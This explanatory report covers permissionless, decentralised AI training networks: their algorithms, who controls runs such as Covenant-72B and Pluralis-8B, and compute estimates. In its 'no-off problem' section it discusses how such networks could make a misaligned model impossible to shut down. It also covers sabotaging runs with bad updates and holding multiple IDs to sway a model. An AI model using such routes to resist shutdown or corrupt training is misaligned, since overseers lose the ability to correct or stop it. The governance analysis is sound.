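# Open and permissionless AI training networks: misuse risks and governance

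## What permissionless training networks are and how they work

A permissionless training network is a group of computers, owned by many unrelated people and companies, that train one AI model together over the internet. Anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without approval. The networks mostly train large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Until recently, only organisations that owned a data centre or could afford to rent one could train a large model.

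The people who build these networks see the data centre as a political problem as well as a technical one. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, which describes an early internet training run by the company Prime Intellect, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) argue that concentrating computing power in a few companies and states creates "significant points of control". People who work on AI rules value those points. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call large data centres an attractive lever for governance because they are easy to detect and have few owners. Both descriptions are accurate, so the openness that lets outsiders build AI also removes the points at which a developer or a state can block its use. The owner of a data centre can turn a customer away, and a government can inspect the building or order the company to stop, but an open network has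 no such controls unless its designers add them.

### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a short program plus a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers measure a model's size by its number of weights. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the program runs through a huge body of text split into tokens (words or parts of words). It predicts each next token and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as ordinary pattern recognition. The hard part is the amount of text and the number of weights, both far larger than in machine learning a decade ago.

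The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it takes far less computation than pre-training. After pre-training INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning on example conversations and tasks. Each round used between 1 and 3.3 billion tokens, at most a third of one per cent of the pre-training text. Access to a model's weights matters in large part because fine-tuning takes so little computation. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model and alter it. When a developer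 publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Distributed, decentralised and permissionless

Writers on the subject use "distributed" and "decentralised" loosely, often to mean the same thing. Kryś and colleagues propose classifying training runs by how many parties contribute computing power and how many locations the machines are in.

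| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised (hypothetical) | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

In this scheme, large companies use distributed training when it is easier to find enough electricity at several sites than at one. The biggest training runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the supply of 80,000 households. A regulator has more sites to inspect in a distributed run, but one company is still responsible for it. Decentralised training is meant to have no single company in charge.

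The usage is not settled. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), another survey, uses "decentralised" for both Meta's Llama 3 and INTELLECT-1, but calls the first "organizational" and the second "community-driven". The survey behind the table defines decentralised training as training without a central coordinating entity, but its example, INTELLECT-1, was organised by Prime Intellect. It acknowledges that no training network was fully decentralised at the time of writing. Coordination can remain in the software, if all updates pass through one server, or in the organisation, if somebody assigns the work and monitors the machines. It is safer to read "decentralised" as describing who owns the hardware, with little or no central coordination, and to ask separately how much coordination remains.

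A decentralised training run may still restrict who can join. Prime Intellect's launch announcement for its INTELLECT-1 run, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute, but contributors had to go through the company's own platform. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that this meant renting H100 chips that Prime Intellect had selected, at about $20 an hour. INTELLECT-1 was therefore decentralised but whitelisted, meaning that only participants the organiser had approved in advance could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classifies it this way, along with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run on Nous Research's Psyche network.

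A permissionless network lets people join without anyone approving them, but it may keep any other kind of barrier. Covenant-72B expected each peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rules out nearly every private household. The software behind another permissionless run, Pluralis-8B, includes a component called the Authorizer, which checks that a new peer is running the right program before admitting it. Participants can meet either requirement without revealing who they are.

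### Why training normally needs a data centre

No single chip can hold a large model and train it in reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. At each step, every group computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one entry for every weight. Before the next step can begin, the groups must average their gradients and apply the result to every copy, which keeps the copies identical.

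*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the heavy demands that training a model across many machines places on hardware. Chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and machines in one cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Internet links between volunteers carry hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times less than a cluster's network. The machines must also be alike, because the slowest one sets the pace of every step, and reliable, because one failure delays all the others. Even good hardware fails often in large training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta could swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy, but where machines come and go every few minutes, a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

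Bandwidth alone is enough to sink the naive approach. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Each update covered 63 million tokens, so the number of updates was

$$\frac{14.8 \times 10^{12}}{63 \times 10^{6}} \approx 235{,}000.$$

Suppose that each peer has a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. For every update it must send and receive one 32-bit number per weight:

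$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 8 \text{ days}.$$

If each update takes eight days, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years. This counts only the time spent sending data, so faster chips would not shorten it. At the same connection speed, the largest model that peers could synchronise in ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters.

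Engineers have found three ways round this. They can make peers synchronise less often and send less each time, split the model between machines, or hand out only the part of training that needs little communication.

### Synchronising rarely and sending less

At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the copies of a model do not have to stay identical throughout. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Every peer starts a round with the same weights and then trains alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps $H$, typically 500. At the end it subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The peers average these differences:

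$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $\theta^{(t-1)}$ denotes the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $\theta_i^{(t)}$ the weights peer $i$ ended up with, and $k$ the number of peers. A second, "outer" optimiser treats $\Delta^{(t)}$ as an ordinary gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. The momentum turned out to matter, since plain averaging performed poorly. The new weights go back to every peer and the next round begins.

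DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 when eight peers trained a model of 150 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A conventional run with the same computing and data scored 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Increasing the interval between communications from 50 steps to 1,000 worsened DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

These models had at most 400 million parameters, and later measurements are less favourable. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one peer to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, a network of 10,000 peers would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised run to produce an equally good model. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates so far beyond eight peers, but the results do suggest that synchronising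 rarely makes training less efficient, and that the loss grows with the number of participants.

Compression shrinks what the peers send when they synchronise. INTELLECT-1 rounded each 32-bit number to 8 bits, a fourfold reduction, and synchronised every 100 steps, which together cut its traffic 400-fold. Lidin and colleagues' method, SparseLoCo, compresses updates further. It divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, rounded to 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record where each number belongs. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits to 896, about 146 times less. Each peer stores whatever it leaves out and adds it to its next update, so small corrections are delayed, not lost. Covenant-72B's peers also worked alone for 30 steps between exchanges, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less than it would have by sending full updates at every step. Nous Research's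 *Democratizing AI* reports that the compressed updates in the company's Psyche network work almost as well when peers send only the plus or minus sign of each value and drop the size, which makes the updates more than three times smaller again.

Google has kept developing DiLoCo for its own purposes. A streaming version synchronises one fragment of the model at a time while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which groups of machines no longer have to keep in step. A central "syncer" collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, waits only for a minimum number of them, and sends merged weights back in the background. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United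 States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Google mainly wants training to survive hardware failures. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a single tightly coupled run that could resize itself around failures did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for sixteen loosely coupled groups.

A volunteer network and one of the largest companies in the world both use the same family of algorithms. An observer can therefore infer something about a run's network connections from its use of DiLoCo, but not who is in charge of it.

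### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo requires every peer to hold a complete copy of the model, which limits what home users can train. At 32 bits per weight, a model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 2.7 terabytes, far more than any consumer graphics card can store. The alternative is to split the model so that each machine holds only part of it.

A language model is a stack of layers that data passes through in order. The Agora system, which the company Pluralis Research built for Pluralis-8B, divides this stack into seven consecutive stages. Each worker machine holds one stage, and several workers hold copies of the same stage. Lighter machines called trainers, which need no graphics card, fetch a batch of text and route it through one worker per stage. The signal travels forward to produce a prediction, then backward to produce the corrections. If a worker fails, the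 trainer picks another with the same stage. Faster workers receive more traffic.

The difficulty moves to passing data between stages, where the intermediate results for one small batch run to hundreds of megabits. Avraham and colleagues restrict those results to a much smaller set of possible values, which reduces the volume about a hundredfold. Workers with the same stage keep their weights roughly in sync by occasionally averaging a small fraction of them in the background. Epoch AI notes that models with wider layers spend relatively less time waiting for the network, because the data passed between stages grows in proportion to the width while the computation grows with its square.

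In a DiLoCo run, every peer has the full weights at the end of each round and could keep a copy. Agora splits the model, so each contributor has only a slice. Avraham and colleagues want the model's value to stay with the people who trained it, and they say that no single party ever possesses the whole model. That claim is easier to accept for contributors than for the operator, since services that Pluralis hosts save checkpoints (copies of the training state) during the run.

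### Farming out the answers

Developers use reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the machine time but needs hardly any communication, because a machine with the current weights can work alone and send back plain text.

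In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) built a network around this division of labour. They started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Unvetted contributors downloaded the latest weights from relay servers, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and returned them. Validators, which are programs that score submitted work and decide whether to accept it, checked that each answer came from the right model. Prime Intellect's trusted machines then collected the approved answers, updated the weights and sent out a new version. Contributors did not have to wait for the new version, because this kind of training still works when the answers come from a version a few steps old. Consumer graphics cards could generate the answers. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating answers used four times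 as much computing as updating the model.

Most of the work in training INTELLECT-2 was thus permissionless, but the step that updates the model was centralised. The project also relied on a model that someone else had paid to pre-train.

### From volunteer computing to CrowdGPT

Borrowing idle computers predates modern AI. El Español's *Alquilar tu ordenador para el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) describes SETI@home, which from 1999 to 2020 used volunteers' machines to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, and IBM's World Community Grid, which used them for other scientific research. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, drew on about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Kryś and colleagues cite it as evidence of how much hardware volunteers can gather, but add that the figure does not carry over directly to AI. The workloads differ because volunteers could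 analyse packets of telescope data independently, while each step in training a model builds on the one before.

Low-communication methods weakened that objection. In August 2024, when Nous Research published early results for the technique behind Psyche, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that if it worked, thousands of home users might train models in the style of SETI@home.

INTELLECT-1 ran from 10 October to 22 November 2024 on hardware from 30 providers on three continents, with at most 14 machines active at once, each containing eight H100 chips. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results. When they were spread around the world, the exchange took a median of 469 seconds, so they spent 83 per cent of their time computing. The run had limits that would be unworkable in an open network. Whenever a machine joined, the others paused for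 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current weights, which was tolerable because new machines joined only every few days. Once, when 4 of 12 machines dropped out together, the team had to go back to a saved copy of the model.

The permissionless pre-training runs of 2026, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, let unvetted peers join during training. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, while Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion and was trained mostly on consumer hardware. People's motives for taking part have also begun to change. SETI@home asked people to donate their computers' idle time, but El Español describes companies, including Evolving Edge, Far Labs and Salad, that offer to pay people for lending idle computers to AI work.

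CrowdGPT is a community project at the consumer end of the range, in which individuals train a shared model on their own machines. Its first model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 657 million parameters and a licence that lets anyone use or modify it. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary home connection can synchronise a model of close to that size, 600 million parameters, in ten minutes without compression. The project published Crowd-v1 with random weights, as a common starting point for participants to download and train together. According to the project's documentation, the model cannot produce coherent text until they have trained it.

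## Finding out who controls a network and who could stop it

The word "permissionless" settles only whether newcomers need somebody's approval to join. Somebody must still choose the training text, decide which updates enter the model and keep the software working, and each of those jobs gives its holder some power over the run. To find out who controls a network, take the jobs one at a time:

1. Who admits participants, and can that party remove them later?
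2. Who supplies the training data?
3. Who scores the work, or decides in some other way which updates count?
4. Who runs the storage that holds the updates and the saved copies of the model?
5. Who pays the participants, and who can change the payments?
6. Who can change the software and the training settings during the run?
7. Who can halt the run?

The next step is to ask what would happen if the party doing each job left or refused to cooperate. If the run would stop, that party has control, even if strangers own most of the hardware. If others could take over within hours and without its consent, it has little control. Technical reports are usually better evidence than launch announcements, because the engineers writing them have to describe which machine does what.

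### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI organised the training of Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) where people earn tokens for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate project with its own owner and token. The training run took place on Subnet 3.

Anyone with suitable hardware could register an ID on the subnet and submit updates without being vetted. In each round, a validator scored the submissions and chose at most 20 to add to the model. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates per round and 16.9 had them accepted, so about three in ten submissions had no effect on the model. The organisers wanted a small surplus of peers so that a spare could step in whenever another dropped out.

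Whoever runs the validator therefore has more say over the model than any participant. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the scoring system, Gauntlet, which came from an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Bittensor allows several validators, each of which must stake tokens as a deposit it could lose. In the earlier run, the validator with the largest stake supplied both the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from and the list of accepted peers. The team did this for simplicity and wrote that later versions could decentralise both. Peers could change their own software, but a peer that combined updates from a different list would drift away from the validator's copy of the model and lose its score and income.

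Covenant AI also prepared the training text, hosted it online and assigned portions to the peers. Each peer uploaded its updates to its own storage account at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and the other peers downloaded them. The 2025 paper lists this dependence on one cloud provider as a disadvantage. During the run, Covenant AI also made routine engineering changes that applied to every peer. When fewer peers joined than it had planned for, it held the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights, flat for 13,500 steps. Later, when the model stopped improving, it cut a second learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

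The payments depended on people outside Covenant AI. Bittensor creates new tokens, called TAO, with every block it adds to the ledger. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, a subnet's share of the new TAO depends mainly on how much TAO the token's holders have staked to it. The validators' scores then determine how much of the subnet's rewards each peer receives.

Three keys control the blockchain's own software. Bittensor's *Governance*, a page of the project's documentation, states that all privileged operations go through the "Triumvirate", a shared account whose keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Any two keys are enough to authorise an operation, and Blockworks reports that nobody else can pause or upgrade the chain. The keyholders are foundation employees, and the foundation has not published their names. Token holders have no vote on the chain because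 the developers removed an older "senate" from the software. A second organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the machines that add blocks.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis did the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps on its own machines and then opened the run to the public. 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

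Each of them needed approval from the Authorizer, a single service that Pluralis runs. Besides its software check, it required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a fast connection and one of certain models of graphics card. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time. Avraham and colleagues counted 3.3 million requests to join, from 612 IP addresses. The Authorizer rejected 99.98 per cent of the requests, nearly nine in ten of those because the run was full. It admitted 208 addresses at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

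Nearly all of these refusals were about capacity or faulty requests rather than who was asking, and in that sense the run was permissionless. But Pluralis could have used the Authorizer to select participants. The company could change the entry requirements during the run, and because credentials were short-lived, it could expel a participant by not renewing them.

Contributors could work only on the five middle stages of the model. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, with 8 and 16 machines respectively, and kept 4 of its own machines in each middle stage. In total it ran 44 machines, alongside some 60 contributors. The first and last stages accounted for about 30 per cent of the pooled computing power. When machines with the same stage averaged their weights, contributors sent in theirs but only Pluralis machines did the averaging, because a contributor who left halfway would have spoiled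 part of the result for everyone. Pluralis also chose the training text, assigned it to the machines that fed it through the model, and saved each stage to cloud storage every 500 steps. Contributors could follow their score and ranking on a public dashboard.

Avraham and colleagues write in their introduction that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but they later state that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The later statement fits the engineering they describe.

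### Why an ID is not a person

The figure of at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B is a count of blockchain IDs. Lidin and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because an ID can pass from one owner to another, but that holds only if nobody had two IDs. The 2025 paper on Gauntlet lists multiple registration among the problems of an open network, because one peer could submit the same update under several IDs. Gauntlet looks for copied work, but a company with 24 suitable chips could run three peers under three IDs without copying anything. The 70 IDs could therefore represent more than 70 people and companies, or far fewer.

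Gauntlet gives owners a reason to merge their IDs, because it squares the scores before it divides up the rewards. Suppose that a peer's score, measured from the lowest on the network, rises in proportion to its hardware. Ten chips working as one peer would then earn a share proportional to

$$10^2 = 100,$$

while the same ten chips registered as ten peers would earn

$$10 \times 1^2 = 10.$$

This works on people who want money. Someone who wants influence over the model has the opposite incentive, to hold several IDs, because each accepted update in Covenant-72B counted about equally. A person who owned five of the 20 accepted IDs would supply about a quarter of the combined update, but the public record would show five separate participants.

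Pluralis-8B's 330 nodes came from 208 admitted addresses. These figures don't show how many people took part, because one address can cover a whole rack of machines and one person can use several addresses. The Authorizer recorded which nodes belonged to each account, so Pluralis could bar an account along with all its machines. An account is more useful than an address for identifying and barring participants, but it doesn't prove who someone is.

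### The two runs beside a whitelisted one

INTELLECT-1, the 2024 run in which Prime Intellect approved all the participants, is a useful comparison.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-1 (whitelisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admits participants** | Nobody; anyone can register an ID | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | Prime Intellect |
| **Supplies data** | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Prime Intellect |
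| **Decides which updates count** | The validator, up to 20 peers a round | Pluralis machines, which do the averaging | Nobody; all approved peers count |
| **Stores updates or saved copies** | Cloudflare, in the peers' own accounts | Pluralis, in cloud storage | The peers and Prime Intellect |
| **Rewards participants** | Bittensor, in tokens | Pluralis, with a public score and ranking | Nobody; contributors paid for the chips |
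| **Changes software and settings** | Covenant AI; three keyholders for the blockchain | Pluralis | Prime Intellect |
| **Could halt training** | Covenant AI, Cloudflare or the keyholders | Pluralis | Prime Intellect |
| **Has the full weights** | Every peer | Pluralis | Every peer |

Pluralis called Pluralis-8B permissionless, but one company did nearly every job, much as in Prime Intellect's whitelisted run. The main difference was that Pluralis assessed machines, whereas Prime Intellect chose contributors. Covenant-72B spread control more widely. This made it easier to interrupt in one respect, because it depended on several separate parties and any of them could have disrupted it by withdrawing.

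### Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor

In April 2026, weeks after the Covenant-72B report came out, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a public quarrel over who controls the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the announcement by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, who called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Dare described the Triumvirate as "decentralization theatre" and said it gave the appearance of shared government while the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and timing token sales to put pressure on the company. The price of TAO fell by 15 per cent within two hours.

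Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, referring to newly created tokens. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had no privileges beyond those of any other token holder. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

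Both men had money and reputation at stake, and they had co-written the 2025 paper on Gauntlet. But Bittensor's own documentation confirms part of Dare's case: three keys control the chain, and there is no vote. In a roadmap for developers, Bittensor calls this arrangement a "centralized model" that is useful at the start but has to be replaced.

The evidence that Steeves personally commands those keys is circumstantial. He was chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation, which employs the keyholders, until February 2026. He is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which runs the block-adding machines. These roles make his influence plausible but do not prove that he gave any order. Even if his denial is accurate and he alone cannot cut off a subnet, somebody can, because the keyholders can change the blockchain's software, presumably including the rules that distribute new tokens.

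Steeves said that the token sales altered the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets just as anyone's trades would. If that is right, a large holder can reduce a project's income on Bittensor simply by selling, without any special powers. Someone who asks only about administrator keys would miss this. This form of control is weak, since other investors can buy what one sells, but anybody with enough money can use it.

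Covenant-72B had finished training before the quarrel, so the quarrel did not test whether anyone could stop a training run. Covenant AI had also published the model's weights, including intermediate versions, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so neither Steeves nor the keyholders could have taken the model back.

### The no-off problem

Dare and Steeves both argued for a network that nobody controls. That lack of control would be a drawback if a powerful model turned out to be dangerous, because nobody could switch it off. Long (2024) named this the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* and called it the most significant long-term risk of the approach. Long, who works at Pluralis and later helped to design Agora, still supports the approach and argues that decentralised training lowers risk on balance.

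In an ordinary company, a few people can stop a model by cutting the power to its servers. In a decentralised network, the model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. To stop it, the participants must all agree to withdraw at about the same time. A model good enough to influence people could also draw in new participants as others left, even if it were not conscious and had no aims of its own.

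Financial rewards make a network harder to stop. If participants earn more when the model performs better, they will be least willing to abandon the most capable models. Existing contributors would have to give up their earnings, and outsiders would have to turn down a profitable chance to replace them.

Long saw one possible way for outsiders to stop a training run they thought dangerous. They could join it repeatedly and submit bad updates until they ruined the model. This would be expensive, and it would work only where the network checks contributions imperfectly, for example by testing a sample and confiscating cheaters' deposits. If checking became nearly perfect and took few resources, sabotage would no longer work, and the remaining option might be to physically disrupt the communication lines. Better protection against sabotage therefore makes a network harder for outsiders to stop.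 Sabotage also works only during training, because a finished model no longer takes updates.

Kryś and colleagues use the term "shutdownability" for the option of shutting down a model that is misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or that people are misusing. They point out that publishing a model's weights does not remove this option completely. Anyone can copy the weights, but running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres that the authorities can find. A network that could both train and run models on its members' own machines would remove this last way to intervene, and there would be no obvious party to hold accountable. The researchers found that people in decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

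Long and Kryś are worried about somewhat different models. Long is concerned with what the paper calls a Protocol Model, whose weights are split among the participants so that nobody can extract a full working copy. Shutting down the whole network would end such a model, but it is hard to get every participant to leave. The maker of an open-weight model can stop training it at any time but has no control over copies that others hold. Whether anyone can stop the training is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can stop the copies, and the answers differ between the two runs of 2026.

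### Stopping Covenant-72B

Covenant AI could have stopped the official run by switching off its validator or withdrawing the training text. The peers would have had no common list of updates to combine and no new scores to earn from. Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts, which would have cut the peers off from one another until they moved to another provider. The software works with any storage service of the same standard type, so this would probably only have delayed the run.

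Bittensor's managers could have stopped the chain, as they did in July 2024 when a thief used a doctored software package to steal about $8 million in TAO. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the thefts began at 7:06 p.m., the Opentensor Foundation noticed at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had put the validators behind a firewall and halted all transactions. A day and a half later the chain had still not resumed. The halt stopped payments, not a training run, but Covenant-72B relied on the chain for registration, scores and rewards, so a halt of that length would have disrupted it badly.

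None of this would have recalled any copies of the model, since every peer had the full weights after each round. Halting the run midway would have left dozens of participants with a half-trained model, which they could have continued training with their own validator, a source of text and enough chips. The practical obstacle would have been organisation and money. After Covenant AI published the weights, that obstacle no longer applied to anyone who only wanted to use or alter the model.

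The power to halt the chain may not last. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a privileged change would need the votes of two Triumvirate members, and up to 32 of the largest subnet owners and validators would then review it. They could cancel the change with 51 per cent against it, or put it into effect at once with 75 per cent in favour. Otherwise it would take effect automatically after one to two days. The plan had not reached the live network by mid-2026, and the review provides no check until the reviewing groups have members. Steeves has set a target of about December 2027 for full decentralisation.

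In 2024, however, the foundation could act to stop the thefts within 15 minutes because it could take the validators offline without a vote or an upgrade. One organisation still runs the machines that add blocks, but Bittensor also plans to let token holders choose who runs them. After that change, a quick halt would need many independent operators to act together.

### Stopping Pluralis-8B

Pluralis had a simpler way to stop training. All text passed through the first and last stages of the model, which ran only on the company's machines, so turning off either stage would have stopped training immediately. The company could also have removed contributors more slowly by refusing to renew their credentials.

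The contributors had no such power. They left 607 times over the 40 days, and a large group dropped out together around step 40,000. The model got worse briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps without any intervention. This supports part of Long's argument. A network built to survive departures will also survive a protest by some of its members, so walking out can stop training only if nearly everyone does it. Even a walkout by every contributor would not have stopped this run, because Pluralis had machines on all seven stages and could have continued at a slower pace, as it had before the public opening.

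Copies of the model are easier to control in the Pluralis-8B run than in Covenant AI's. Contributors held only the middle stages, which contain 20 of the model's 32 layers. Even if they had pooled the layers from all 330 of their nodes, they would have lacked the other 12 and the parts that turn words into numbers at the start and numbers into words at the end. They could have tried to train replacements, but they had no working model to copy. Pluralis had the whole model because it ran machines on every stage. As long as it keeps the first and last stages to itself, it can withdraw the model by deleting its own copies. Once it publishes them, it will no longer be able to withdraw the model, as is already the case for Covenant AI.

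### A network with no operator

A fully peer-to-peer network would have no switch like the ones Pluralis and Covenant AI had. In the design Kryś and colleagues describe, the participants' machines start and coordinate all the work. Newcomers join without anyone's approval, other participants check their work with cryptographic proofs, and a replacement for a failed machine gets its instructions from its neighbours. The answer to all seven questions would be "the participants together". A government that wanted to stop the run would have no company to send an order to, but it could still act against individual chip owners or the internet connections between them, and outsiders could still try Long's sabotage.

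Kryś and colleagues knew of no such network in 2025, and neither of the two permissionless runs of 2026 was one. Long's list of five properties that large-scale decentralised training needs helps show what they lacked. The training must work over slow connections, split the model between machines, let participants come and go, cope with unequal hardware, and keep going even when some participants are malicious. In 2024 no system had all five. Agora now has the first four. For the fifth, it relies on the Authorizer to keep bad participants out and on Pluralis's own machines to do the averaging. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but only because a validator could reject their work.

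The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs had stopping points because the engineers still needed a trusted party, not because anyone designed the stopping points as safety features. Both teams want to remove them. Avraham and colleagues say they are aiming for a protocol with no central orchestration, and the 2025 paper on Gauntlet describes the leading validator's role as a temporary simplification. A small network with no operator may already exist, but neither run used one.

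## Estimating how capable a model the network can train

A network that nobody can stop is more worrying if it can train powerful models. The usual way to judge this is to estimate how much computing a training run used, how much of it was wasted, and how good a model other developers get from the same amount. The first estimate is easy because anyone can make it from two published numbers.

### Training compute

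The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Pluralis-8B had 8.6 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (8.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (500 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{22}.$$

Avraham and colleagues measured $3.08 \times 10^{22}$, about a fifth more than the formula gives. The difference may arise because Agora's workers discard their intermediate results after passing them on and later have to recalculate them, and the formula doesn't count that extra computation. An error of a fifth hardly matters when comparing runs that differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

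Covenant-72B had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The token count is an estimate. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, peers sent only their updates, so the organisers had to infer the count from the number of active peers, the settings and the expected speed of the hardware.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, $N$ should be the number of active parameters. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* describes one, Trinity Large, from a small American company whose staff had also worked on INTELLECT-1. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens.

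Outsiders have to estimate the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP as 100 times larger than xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time of writing in 2025. This implies that Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
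| **Pluralis-8B** | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 19,000 times more |
| **INTELLECT-1** | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 8,300 times more |
| **Consilience** | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1,700 times more |
| **Covenant-72B** | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 1,050 times more |
| **Llama 2 70B** (data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 600 times more |
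| **Trinity Large** (data centre) | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 380 times more |

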